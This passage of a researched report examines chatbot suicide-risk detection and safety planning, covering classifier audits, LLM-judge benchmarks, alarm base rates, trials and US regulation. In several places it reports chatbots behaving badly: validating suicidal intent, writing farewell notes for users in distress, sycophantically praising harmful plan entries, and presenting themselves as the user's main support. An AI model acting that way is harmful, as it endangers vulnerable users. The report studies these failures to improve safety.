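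Ash's classifier works in two stages. The first converts the user's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags anything that might indicate risk. This stage is set to miss as little as possible, so it lets through many false alarms. A slower language model then checks the flagged text. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. Because the classifier works independently of the chatbot, it can catch a disclosure the chatbot has mishandled. But it can also show a banner to someone who is only describing an attempt from years ago.

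A judge is another language model with written instructions for assessing a transcript. It can detect a gradual change that no single message reveals. In the Ash study, the judge read conversations after they had ended, which helps a company measure its failures but comes too late to help the users in those conversations. Human reviewers can weigh an ambiguous remark more carefully, but they normally read only the conversations that software has selected.

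### What detectors miss

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six leading models mostly handled open talk of suicide well in a test but did worse with indirect signs. Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay for advice on high-risk conversations, ran the test using 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by fifty clinicians. Its co-founder also said that the quality of the models' advice tends to fall in long conversations. Mpathic has a commercial interest in such problems, but the pilot with Gemini also found trouble with an indirect remark.

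A detector can miss suicide risk in a long conversation because it doesn't recognise the cues, or because it treats each one as slightly worrying but never adds them up. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes these failures. A simulated young person sends 25 messages about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend and captioning holiday photos. In one version, five cues appear at intervals of five messages. In the other, all five appear together in message 21. A model that responds to the combined message but not to the scattered cues has failed to connect them.

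A model can also validate suicidal intent, which is worse than saying nothing. The supplement on long conversations in *DistressBench* (2026), a set of crisis conversations written by clinicians and counsellors, includes transcripts in which this happened. Testers wrote these conversations to provoke failures, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Users can also express distress without stating it, through requests for fiction or help with practical tasks. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that in Transluce's simulations, most models were too willing to help with suicide-related stories and farewell notes even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Models increasingly advised the user to seek support but supplied the requested text in the same reply, which would pass a test that only checks for a crisis number.

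Users also write about other people, such as a suicidal friend. They need advice on helping the friend, which a crisis script addressed to the user wouldn't give. The GPT-5 models answered such a question directly at least 99 per cent of the time, and Ash did so 85 per cent of the time. But Insel points out in *Chatbot Safety* that people also use "my friend wants to know" to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and some of them may be asking for themselves. A single message often doesn't show whether the friend is real, so the chatbot should also ask how the user is doing.

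### The audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash

Most tests use invented conversations. Stamatis and colleagues also audited 20,000 real ones, from Ash users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the others are at Northwestern University and New York University. The judge checked every conversation four times for suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury (deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die). Two clinical psychologists read each conversation that the judge flagged but the classifier had not.

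| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Runs in which the judge had to flag risk | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for psychologists to review | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

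The classifier missed 80 conversations that the psychologists considered risky. In 77 of them, Ash itself gave crisis resources. The other three involved self-injury, not suicide. In one, the user typed only an abbreviation for self-harm in the last message. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash helped the user through an urge to self-harm without giving crisis resources, and the user later left a grateful comment.

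Dividing 3 by 800 gives the reported false-negative rate of 0.38 per cent. Stamatis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the psychologists never saw conversations that both the judge and the classifier missed. The psychologists also saw fewer doubtful cases in December because the threshold was stricter, so the absence of failures that month is weaker evidence than it looks.

The denominator also makes the rate look better. A false-negative rate normally divides the missed cases by all the real ones, but the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. Even if all 456 of the classifier's detections were real, there were only 536 known cases, and the rate would be 0.56 per cent. On the same assumption, the classifier alone missed 15 per cent of them. The difference between the two rates is good evidence for using more than one detector.

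The judge's instructions also affect what the audit could find. The judge is instructed not to flag some passive ideation, or self-harm urges that the user is resisting, and to treat an explicit denial of intent as strong evidence of safety. So a user could meet level 1 of the Columbia scale and never reach a psychologist. Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, finds the audit reassuring but notes that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked.

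The audit shows that a layered system can catch most of the risk that a careful automated review can find. It did not measure how many users received an unnecessary crisis banner or what happened to users afterwards.

### Scoring the response with VERA-MH

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed by Spring Health, a company that provides mental health care. A language model plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and a third model judges the whole conversation. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a version with 100 simulated users, 90 of them at low, medium or high risk and 10 at none. The judge rates five things:

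- whether the chatbot detects potential risk
- whether it confirms the risk by asking about it
- whether it guides the user to human care
- whether it is supportive
- whether it respects the limits of AI

For each criterion, the judge works through a series of mostly yes-or-no questions about possible faults, starting with the most serious. The first fault it finds sets the rating, either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". A chatbot is rated "best practice" only if the judge finds no faults. Confirming the risk includes finding out how immediate it is, because that determines what the chatbot should do next.

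Bentley and colleagues checked an earlier version of the test against clinicians, using 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. A majority view evens out differences between individual clinicians, so the higher figure doesn't mean the judge is more reliable than a clinician. When they counted the judge as a fourth rater, overall agreement was 0.76.

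Average agreement was good, but some differences were serious. When two clinicians disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm". The judge missed 15 to 23 per cent of the ratings clinicians had placed in the harmful category, depending on the model used. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, so an outside group might agree less.

The most useful result for safety planning is that, in half of the conversations, the judge found that the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. A chatbot that gives a crisis number without asking about these may have noticed the risk, but it cannot tell whether the user needs a safety plan or an ambulance. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues found that the model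 they tested became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk accumulated.

VERA-MH scores only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or escalation to a human outside the conversation, so it may underrate a product that relies on a separate classifier and a banner. The simulated users in the validation study were all adults, and no conversation ran past 20 turns.

### Why most alarms would be false

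Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when few users are at risk. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and 0.15 per cent of them are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Suppose also that a detector checks each user once a week, catches 95 per cent of those at risk (its sensitivity) and ignores 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
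|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.2 million | 798.8 million | 800 million |
| Alarm | 1.14 million | 7.99 million | 9.13 million |
| No alarm | 0.06 million | 790.81 million | 790.87 million |

About one in eight alarms is correct (1.14 million of 9.13 million). Catching everyone at risk would barely change that share. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86 per cent. The same detector would do much better in a mental health chatbot, where a larger share of users is at risk. If that share were 2.5 per cent, about seven in ten alarms would be correct. A good result from Ash therefore doesn't show that a detector would work as well in ChatGPT.

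If people spent two minutes reviewing each of the 9.13 million alarms, the work would take about 300,000 hours a week, or roughly 8,700 people reviewing for 35 hours each. A second automated check could greatly reduce this work. If it also caught 95 per cent of real cases and rejected 95 per cent of false ones, about 1.5 million alarms would remain, and nearly three-quarters of them would be real cases. But the second check would also miss another 57,000 people at risk. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic when both analyse the same ambiguous words.

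The chatbot can do a simpler second check by asking the user directly. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary question, which most people can easily dismiss. Some people at risk will deny it, so the chatbot should keep watching for signs of risk after a denial. With this check in place, reviewers could concentrate on conversations with signs of intent or immediate danger, and on any case where the service is considering a step that is hard to undo, such as alerting a relative. Because only one alarm in eight is correct, no service should take such a step automatically.

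### How well clinicians predict suicide

Clinicians also recognise suicide risk imperfectly. A 2017 meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues found that traditional risk factors predict suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Insel cites an older report that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder at the time. Their clinicians had training, screening tools and often months of contact. Like chatbots, clinicians are also trying to predict a rare event, because even among psychiatric patients, few die by suicide in any given month.

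Recognising suicidal thoughts that someone has expressed is easier than predicting who will act on them. Ash's audit and VERA-MH test recognition and response, but neither shows that a chatbot can predict an attempt. Clinicians may be little better at prediction, but they can watch the patient's face, speak to a relative and see the patient again the next day, which gives them some chance to correct a mistaken judgement.

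The SPI doesn't require clinicians to predict accurately who will attempt suicide. They can offer a plan to anyone who has suicidal thoughts and is able to discuss them. A chatbot could do the same, as long as it asks plainly about suicidal thoughts and, before offering a plan, checks whether the user can stay safe for the next few hours.

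## Writing the warning signs, coping strategies and distractions with a chatbot

Software needs less outside help with the first three steps of the safety plan than with the later ones. The user supplies the content, nobody else has to answer a telephone, and the user can change a poor entry later. Even so, chatbots often skip these steps. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), which catalogues errors that language models make with patients, includes cases where the model detected a risk of suicide or self-harm but offered only a crisis line, not a structured plan.

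### A procedure for the dialogue

After the safety check, a chatbot can begin as a clinician does, by asking the user to describe their last crisis. It can ask what was happening beforehand, what the user noticed first and what made the urge weaken. It doesn't need to know what method of self-harm the user considered, and it should move the conversation on if the user starts to describe one. The chatbot can then pick out possible warning signs from the user's account and suggest them in the user's own words.

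The chatbot also needs some way to decide whether an answer is specific enough. Donnelly, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings*, use a scale from 0 (no response) to 3 (highly specific). Among warning signs, "Moody" scores 1, "Not sleeping well" scores 2 and "Clenched fists" scores 3. The scale is useful for deciding when to ask again, but it has gaps. "Any suicidal thoughts, plans, or intentions" also scores 3, although a user who notices these is already well into a crisis. Two entries worth 2 points each can also score 3 if the user joins them with "and". A chatbot should therefore check how useful an entry would be as well as how detailed it is:

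| Step | First question | Ask again if the answer | Then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning signs | What did you notice first, before things got really bad? | Could describe almost anyone, or appears only at the height of a crisis | Would you notice it at the time? |
| 2. Coping alone | What took your mind off it, even for ten minutes? | Names only a category such as "exercise", depends on another person, or involves alcohol or drugs | Could you start it within a few minutes, late at night? |
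| 3. Distraction | Who is easy to be around, and where can you go to be among people? | Gives no name or place, or requires the user to talk about the crisis | Will the person be awake, or the place open? |

One or two follow-up questions per entry are probably enough. If the user still has nothing to add, the chatbot can leave the line blank, since Stanley and Brown allow patients to skip a step. The user then orders the entries, with the earliest warning sign and the easiest activity first, because someone in a crisis may try only one thing. The chatbot asks how likely the user is to do each activity and what might get in the way. Finally, it reads the whole plan back and saves it only after the user has made any corrections and approved it.

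Ordinary program code should control this sequence, including the limit on repeated questions and the rule against saving an unapproved entry. The language model then only has to word the questions and assess the answers. If it also has to track the procedure, it may not return to the right step after the user changes the subject, and it could easily omit the question about obstacles.

### Making a vague entry usable

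Suppose a user writes "listen to music" as something he can do alone to cope. Rather than just accept this, a good chatbot asks what he listened to on the last bad evening. He says he played songs he used to share with his former partner, and they made him feel worse. The chatbot asks whether anything else held his attention that night. He remembers arguing with a football phone-in on the radio for a quarter of an hour while he washed the dishes.

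The chatbot then asks what might stop him from doing that again. He says there isn't always a phone-in on, and when he is low he can't face choosing something else. He decides to save three episodes on his phone now, while he is calm, and rates his chance of using them at 7 out of 10. The chatbot reads the new entry back: "Play a saved football phone-in in the kitchen and wash up."

The follow-up questions mattered because the original entry could have sent him back to the songs that had made his last crisis worse.

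A service could store the first three steps of his plan like this:

```json
{
  "approved_by_user": "2026-12-02",
  "warning_signs": [
    {"text": "I leave the post unopened and skip dinner", "origin": "user"},
    {"text": "I start thinking nobody would miss me at work", "origin": "user"}
  ],
  "coping_alone": [
    {"text": "Play a saved football phone-in in the kitchen and wash up",
     "origin": "user", "likelihood": 7,
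     "obstacle": "Can't face choosing something",
     "solution": "Three episodes saved on my phone"},
    {"text": "Take a hot shower", "origin": "chatbot", "likelihood": 5}
  ],
  "distraction": [
    {"text": "Ring Sam about the match", "kind": "person",
     "discuss_crisis": false},
    {"text": "The café by the station", "kind": "place",
     "open_until": "23:00"}
  ]
}
```

Each list gives the entries in the order the user will try them. In a crisis, he needs to see only the text of each entry, not the other fields. The "origin" field records whether he or the chatbot thought of an entry, so a company can check whether its chatbot is writing people's plans for them. The "discuss_crisis" field distinguishes the people the user would tell about a crisis from those who are only good company, such as Sam.

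### What young adults wanted

In *Automated Digital Safety Planning Interventions for Young Adults*, Meyerhoff, Popowski and colleagues (2025) asked 30 Americans aged 18 to 24 with recent suicidal thoughts to discuss, in a private online forum, how an automated plan delivered by text message should work. Many liked the idea of managing a crisis themselves, partly because some had had bad experiences asking for help. One participant said a campus therapist had laughed at her problems.

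Several participants wanted help with ideas for their plans. One said their main difficulty with safety plans was not knowing what to put in them, and suggested that the service ask about a person's interests. Participants also wanted to edit the plan as their circumstances changed. One said that a long chain of messages would discourage them from replying, which is a good reason to limit follow-up questions, even though asking more might produce a more detailed plan.

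Participants wanted to know in advance what the service would do with their answers, whether a person would read them, and what would lead it to report someone. A chatbot should explain this before it asks about the user's last crisis. Some participants worried more about a friend glancing at their phone than about hackers, so the chatbot's notifications should not mention suicide.

The participants had responded to an advertisement on a mental health website, and Meyerhoff and colleagues excluded anyone with a strong desire to die. The participants described what they would want from such a service but did not test one in a crisis.

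### ReachCare

Larkin, Tulu and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality*, compared a chatbot-style safety plan with plans made with a clinician. They randomised 47 patients who had screened positive for suicide risk in the emergency department of a large American teaching hospital. Sixteen were assigned to complete a plan on a tablet, 15 with a clinician in the room and 16 with a clinician by video. One patient in the video group withdrew.

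The tablet app, called ReachCare, began with a short video. It then presented cues and questions in a chat-style interface. The patient typed the answers, then reviewed and edited the plan. The clinicians also had software that suggested wording and guided them through the steps.

| Median result | Tablet | Clinician in the room | Clinician by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 minutes | 38 minutes | 42.5 minutes |
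| Plan quality, out of 38 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| Acceptability, out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| Step 2 lines filled, out of 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Step 5 lines filled, out of 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The tablet took less than half as long as a clinician, and patients found it very easy to use. Patients tended to fill in their own coping strategies more completely on the tablet, and the professional contacts in Step 5 more completely with a clinician. The second difference doesn't show in the medians, but the middle half of patients filled two or three Step 5 lines on the tablet and three or four with a clinician. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both make sense, because patients know what distracts them and clinicians know the local services.

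With about 15 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in quality. The score also covered only whether each line of the plan had specific enough content, which a researcher rated 0, 1 or 2 without knowing how the patient had made the plan. It did not measure whether the patient had worked out what might stop them from using the plan, which the clinicians may have spent some of the extra time on.

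The patients also had hospital protection that chatbot users lack. Staff had 45 of the 47 patients under observation, 41 were on an involuntary hold, and 29 went on to a psychiatric admission or transfer. The research team approached only 144 of the 592 patients who screened positive during its shifts, often leaving others out because they were too ill, too agitated or unable to take part. The paper reports no clinical outcomes, although the wider trial included three months of follow-up. The app's developers are among the paper's authors.

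An earlier tablet app, Jaspr Health, also had promising results in an emergency department. *Using a Tablet-Based App to Deliver Evidence-Based Practices for Suicidal Patients* reports that all 14 patients who used its chatbot completed a crisis plan, and that they spent a median of 85 minutes on the app. Patients in hospital will evidently work through a plan on a screen, but people alone at home may not.

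ReachCare achieved its results with prepared questions, so a company that uses a language model should test whether the model's follow-up questions produce better plans than a well-designed form. If they don't, the form is the better choice because it is cheaper and much less likely to respond in an unexpected way.

### Self-guided and collaborative plans

Some of the clinician's contribution may come before the plan is written. In *Collaboration matters*, Lohani, Bryan and colleagues (2024) randomised 82 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or a history of suicidal behaviour, of whom 66 completed the study. Half were assigned to answer the Columbia scale's questions in an interview and half to tell a clinician the story of their last crisis. Within each half, some filled in the Stanley-Brown form themselves, while others wrote a similar crisis response plan with the clinician. Participants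 rated their suicidal thoughts three times a day for two weeks before and after the session.

| | Filled in the form themselves | Wrote a plan with the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia scale interview | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Story of the last crisis | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The table shows how much suicidal ideation fell in each group. Lohani and colleagues present the figures as effect sizes, but the figures match the differences between the group averages on a logarithmic scale. On that reading, ideation fell by about 9 and 11 per cent after the interview, and by about 23 and 18 per cent after the story. Telling the story made a clear difference, but writing the plan with a clinician had no significant effect.

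This supports having a chatbot begin with the user's last crisis, but it doesn't show that software can replace the human listener. Even in the self-guided groups, a clinician explained the form, answered questions and then reviewed the plan for obstacles. The two kinds of plan also differed in format and content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of collaboration. The study was small and did not measure suicide attempts.

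Text may suit some people better than speech. *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth* (Gorka, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) randomised 51 adolescents aged 14 to 18 to crisis response planning by text chat, the same planning in person, or a self-guided safety plan online. Two weeks later, about 40 per cent no longer reported suicidal thoughts in the past week, with no difference between the groups. The severity of suicidal thoughts fell in the chat and self-guided groups but not in the in-person group.

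According to Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), which led the study, teenagers in the chat group were also more satisfied than those seen in person and more likely to use their plans. The announcement does not specify who typed the replies, but they seem to have come from a human therapist. If so, the trial compared typing to a therapist with talking to one, and provides little evidence about replacing the therapist with a language model. It also had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come from the crisis passing on its own.

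The evidence for digital plans more generally is also limited. *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits* cites two pilot studies in which suicidal ideation fell and a larger one in which people reported coping better, but none followed participants for more than three months.

### Language models as scorers of plans

A language model could also check a plan someone else has written. Donnelly and colleagues, who include Gregory Brown, tested GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and o3-mini on 266 plans from 61 outpatient clinics in New York State. Trained raters had already scored the same entries from 0 to 3.

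Clinicians often accept vague entries. The raters scored 45 per cent of the coping strategies as general and only 20 per cent as highly specific. Warning signs were more specific, with 18 per cent scored as general and 39 per cent as highly specific. A chatbot's generic plan may therefore be no worse than those from some clinics, but that is a low standard for an intervention that depends on personal detail.

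The models did poorly on the full four-level scale. Their average scores on an accuracy measure from 0 to 100 were between 38 and 52 for warning signs, and between 53 and 60 for coping strategies. Merging two of the levels raised the best results to about 79 and 81, respectively. Even then, o3-mini recognised only half of the highly specific coping strategies, though it overrated only 6 per cent of the general or somewhat specific ones.

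A chatbot with the same tendencies would rarely mistake a vague coping strategy for a highly specific one, but it would keep questioning people who had already given a good answer. Unnecessary questioning is the safer mistake, though it could drive away users who want a short conversation. The models are old, and newer ones may well do better. The study did not cover Step 3 because removing names and other personal information had left too many of that step's entries blank.

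A high score also doesn't show that an entry is true, because a language model can easily invent a detailed activity that the user has never tried and won't do. Automated scoring may be more useful for giving clinicians feedback on plans they have written with patients, as Donnelly and colleagues intend. *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals* (Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on clinicians, who use a chatbot to practise safety planning.

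### How the dialogue can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to fill the plan with the chatbot's ideas. A tired user who is offered deep breathing, a walk and a warm drink may accept all three, and the plan will look complete. Making no suggestions would be no better, since people often need help getting started. The chatbot should first ask what has worked before, then about the user's interests, and only then suggest one or two activities based on the answers. If most of the entries still come from the chatbot, it should tell the user that the plan needs more work.

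A chatbot may also agree too readily. The legal news site Mondaq reports that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised this problem, known as sycophancy, as a risk of generative AI in mental health. A user writing a safety plan might list the pub as a distraction, or someone they have just described as cruel. A clinician would question either entry. If the chatbot praises such entries, the plan could make the next crisis worse, so the chatbot needs to be able to disagree kindly and explain why.

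Developers can also make the mistake of having the chatbot ask for a promise close to the no-suicide contract that Stanley and Brown rejected. *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4 chatbot that helps the user make a coping plan, then seeks an "unequivocal commitment" to follow it and to refrain from self-harm for the time being. Twenty psychology professionals rated the chatbot at about 6 out of 7 on most questions, including whether it had calmed their emotions. We cannot tell from their ratings how it would affect a suicidal user.

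Finally, a user may want to list "talk to the chatbot" as a coping strategy under Step 2, and this may help some people. But talking to a chatbot gives the user little practice in coping alone and no contact with other people, and it can keep their attention on the crisis when a distraction would draw it away. The plan also has to work when the phone is dead or the service is down.

Chatbots sometimes encourage this reliance. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, the models that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports that users come to depend on chatbots. Some young adults in the text-message study feared that an automated plan could leave people more isolated. If a user wants the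 chatbot in the plan, it should be one entry among several, and the chatbot should help the user find at least one activity that doesn't need a screen.

### When online skills training was followed by more self-harm

The largest relevant trial suggests that teaching someone a few coping skills can do harm. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) randomised 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts at four American health systems. One group received usual care. Another was also offered care management, with regular outreach and help to arrange follow-up. The third was offered online training in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches people to manage intense emotions. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, opposite action (doing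 the reverse of what an emotion urges) and paced breathing. A coach supported the training by message.

Over 18 months, an estimated 3.92 per cent of the skills group harmed themselves, compared with 3.27 per cent of the usual-care group. That is roughly one extra person for every 150 offered the training. The rate of first self-harm was 29 per cent higher in the skills group (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5 per cent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). Care management made no significant difference.

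Some or all of the increase could be due to chance, since the interval only just excludes no effect. The results for severe self-harm and for a broader definition of self-harm also showed increases, but these were not statistically significant. The analysis counted everyone offered training, though only 39 per cent actively took part. If the training harmed only those who took part, it must have raised their risk by about 1.7 percentage points, a large effect for a short course. But unwelcome contact or closer monitoring can't easily explain the result, because the care-management group had both and showed no clear increase.

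Nobody knows why the training might have done harm. Perhaps some people tried the skills, found they did not help and felt more hopeless. Others may have put off seeking better help. The trial did not test either explanation.

The training taught everyone the same four skills, whereas a good safety plan contains activities the person has chosen and tells them when to turn to other people and professionals. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022) points out that the participants had access to specialist mental health care, so the results may not apply to people without it. Simon and colleagues, quoted by Psychiatric News (2022), wrote that their findings do not argue against systematic efforts to address suicide risk.

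Even so, the trial closely resembles what a poor safety-planning chatbot would do. Such a chatbot would send standard coping advice to very many people with suicidal thoughts, with little human contact, and many would soon stop using it. Paced breathing and mindfulness are the kind of generic entries a language model tends to suggest. The trial doesn't justify abandoning Steps 1 to 3, but it is a strong reason to personalise them and keep them attached to the later steps. It is also a strong reason to measure self-harm before offering the plan to millions of people, because a trial that measured only satisfaction or plan quality would have missed this result.

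### Therapy, medical devices and the template

In the United States, how the law treats a chatbot depends on what it does, who offers it and how they describe it. Illinois's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy includes any service provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, and companies can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

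A blank safety plan with instructions very probably counts as self-help. A chatbot that asks about the user's last crisis and helps revise the answers is harder to classify, because it looks more like a service to improve mental health. A company that calls this "therapy" would clearly be at risk, but one that presents it as a guided self-help form has a reasonable argument for the exemption, though the wording does not settle the question. The follow-up questions that make a plan more personal also make the chatbot look more like a therapist.

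The Act is more explicit about clinics. Licensed professionals may not let AI conduct "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes emotional support and work on treatment plans, and they may not use AI to detect emotions or mental states. An Illinois therapist who had a patient write a safety plan with an AI chatbot would probably break the first rule, even if the therapist reviewed the plan afterwards. So the law may restrict a supervised chatbot more clearly than an unsupervised one that its maker calls self-help.

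The FDA's approach depends on the product's intended use and its risk. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gives three examples:

| FDA approach | Example |
|---|---|
| Not a medical device | An app with daily motivational tips |
| May be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules | An app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to people diagnosed with anxiety |
| Regulated as a device | An app that provides behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside supervised treatment |

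Steps 1 to 3 look most like the second example because they help a person practise coping skills. But the users are suicidal, and according to the law firm Venable (2025), the FDA plans to give higher-risk uses more scrutiny. A product offered for treating suicidal patients or preventing suicide attempts would probably fall into the third group. A general-purpose chatbot that helps with a safety plan when a user asks probably would not, because its maker does not offer it for that purpose. Data & Society objects to this sort of distinction because people use chatbots for mental health however they are labelled, and some developers choose the label to avoid regulation.

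Venable reported in December 2025 that the FDA had not approved any generative AI tool for mental health. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency's advisers were reluctant to recommend a therapy chatbot for people at risk of suicide without a clinician's oversight. The FDA relaxed some of its digital health policies in January 2026, but the changes described in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) concern wellness products that take physical measurements and software that advises health care providers. They do not clearly apply to a chatbot that writes a plan with a suicidal user. Most digital mental health products are wellness apps that the FDA has neither reviewed nor authorised, so finding a similar app in an app store does not mean the agency considers it safe.

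Stanley and Brown hold the copyright to the safety plan template. The notice on the 2021 version permits individual use but requires written permission to change the form or use it in an electronic medical record. A person can therefore fill in their own copy and ask a chatbot for help with the wording. A company that builds the form into its product should get permission first, especially if it shortens the steps or rewrites the headings. Copyright generally protects a form's wording and layout but not the underlying method, so a company could write its own plan based on the same ideas. It should not present that plan as the Stanley-Brown Safety Plan.

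## Naming people to turn to, and alerting them

A person can work through the first three steps of a safety plan without telling anyone about the suicidal thoughts, but Step 4 involves telling someone. A chatbot can help the user decide whom to tell and what to say. A company can also build a system that contacts the chosen person on the user's behalf, which a paper plan cannot do. OpenAI has offered such a system to adult ChatGPT users since May 2026.

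### Choosing a confidant

Stanley and Brown have the clinician and patient weigh the pros and cons of telling someone about a crisis. A brother, for example, might come round and stay with the patient, or he might panic, lose his temper or ring the rest of the family. The patient usually knows which is more likely, so the clinician mostly needs to ask. If possible, they also find someone close to the patient who can see the plan. One person in *Context, Timing and Individualized Care* had sent a plan to a circle of friends so that they would know how to help. Others had contacts who reminded them to watch for warning signs and practise coping skills.

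The person who is best at distracting someone can be the wrong person to confide in. In the earlier example, the football fan rings Sam about the match, and those calls help because they are about football. If he tells Sam about his suicidal thoughts and Sam takes it badly, he may lose the distraction as well as the support. Even if Sam takes it well, later calls may turn into check-ups. Good company is enough for a distraction, but a confidant has to stay calm, ask direct questions and be willing to get help.

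With adolescents, the clinician looks for key adults to include in the plan. Stanley and Brown let the adolescent help judge which relatives have a calming influence, and warn against listing relatives the adolescent often fights with, which may rule out a parent. The clinician can coach relatives to help the adolescent use the plan. Teenagers interviewed for *Developing a Safety Planning Smartphone App to Support Adolescents’ Self-Management* stressed making sure that contacts are willing, and one had asked each contact beforehand.

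Some people have nobody suitable to name. A participant in the Scottish pilot by O'Connor and colleagues had few people to rely on at the time and wrote down unrealistic suggestions. A chatbot should accept a blank line and go on to professional contacts, because listing someone the user will never ring makes the plan look stronger than it is. People interviewed for *Developing a Co‐Produced Practice Framework to Support Personalised Safety Planning* suggested peer support as an alternative to family and friends.

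A chatbot can ask most of the clinician's questions about a possible contact, such as how the person reacted the last time the user told them something hard, whether they are part of what is upsetting the user, and whether the user could reach them at two in the morning. It can then help the user draft a first message and leave the user to send it. But it has only the user's account to rely on, while a clinician may notice a patient hesitate over a name and can often speak to a relative in the waiting room.

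### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult for the company to alert if the user seems to be in serious danger. There are checks at each stage, but none covers whether telling the nominated adult would help, which is the clinician's main question.

| Stage | What happens | What it confirms | What it leaves open |
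|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | The user enters a name and email address in settings, and preferably a phone number, then ticks a consent box | The user agreed at the time | Whether this person would help or make matters worse |
| Acceptance | The contact has one week to accept an invitation | Someone saw the invitation and was willing | Whether they will be awake, free or nearby in a crisis |
| Automated flag | Software detects talk of suicide that may signal a serious safety concern | The conversation looks worrying | Whether the user is really in danger |
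| Notice to the user | ChatGPT warns that OpenAI may alert the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them | The user has had a warning | Whether the user will reach out |
| Human review | Trained staff review the situation, usually aiming to finish in under an hour | A person also found the conversation worrying | How the user is by then |
| Alert | The contact gets a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app | OpenAI sent a message | Whether the contact has read it or reached the user |

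Human review is essential because most automated flags are likely to be false at ChatGPT's scale. The notice to the user also matters because, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user who has not received it can be sure that the contact will not get an alert. The notice is also the fastest part of the process, since it encourages the user to call the contact before any reviewer has read the conversation. This matches Stanley and Brown's intention for Step 4, in which the user makes the call.

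The alert gives only the general reason, that the user discussed suicide in a potentially concerning way, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no chat content, which protects the user's privacy and probably makes people more willing to sign up. But the contact then knows less than the reviewer, and can't tell from the alert whether to send a text or drive over.

The friend has to ask the person to find out how serious the danger is. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicidal thoughts and any intention to act soon, offer to stay while the person rings a crisis line, and call the emergency services if the danger is immediate. If they get no answer, it advises them to try reaching the person another way or contact someone else who could check on them. This is sound advice, but it gives an untrained friend much of the work of a risk assessment.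 OpenAI tells contacts that they are not solely responsible for the person's safety, but a friend who rings all evening and gets no reply may still feel responsible.

Participants in the co-produced framework study worried about this burden on relatives and friends, and wanted them to have support of their own. They also objected to clinicians who involve a relative only at the end, by handing over the finished plan. Trusted Contact involves the contact even less, because the invitation explains the role but does not include a safety plan. However, OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* encourages users to talk to the person first and agree on what kind of check-in would help. A user could share a safety plan in that conversation, so the contact would know what to do if an alert arrived.

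### Alerts to parents

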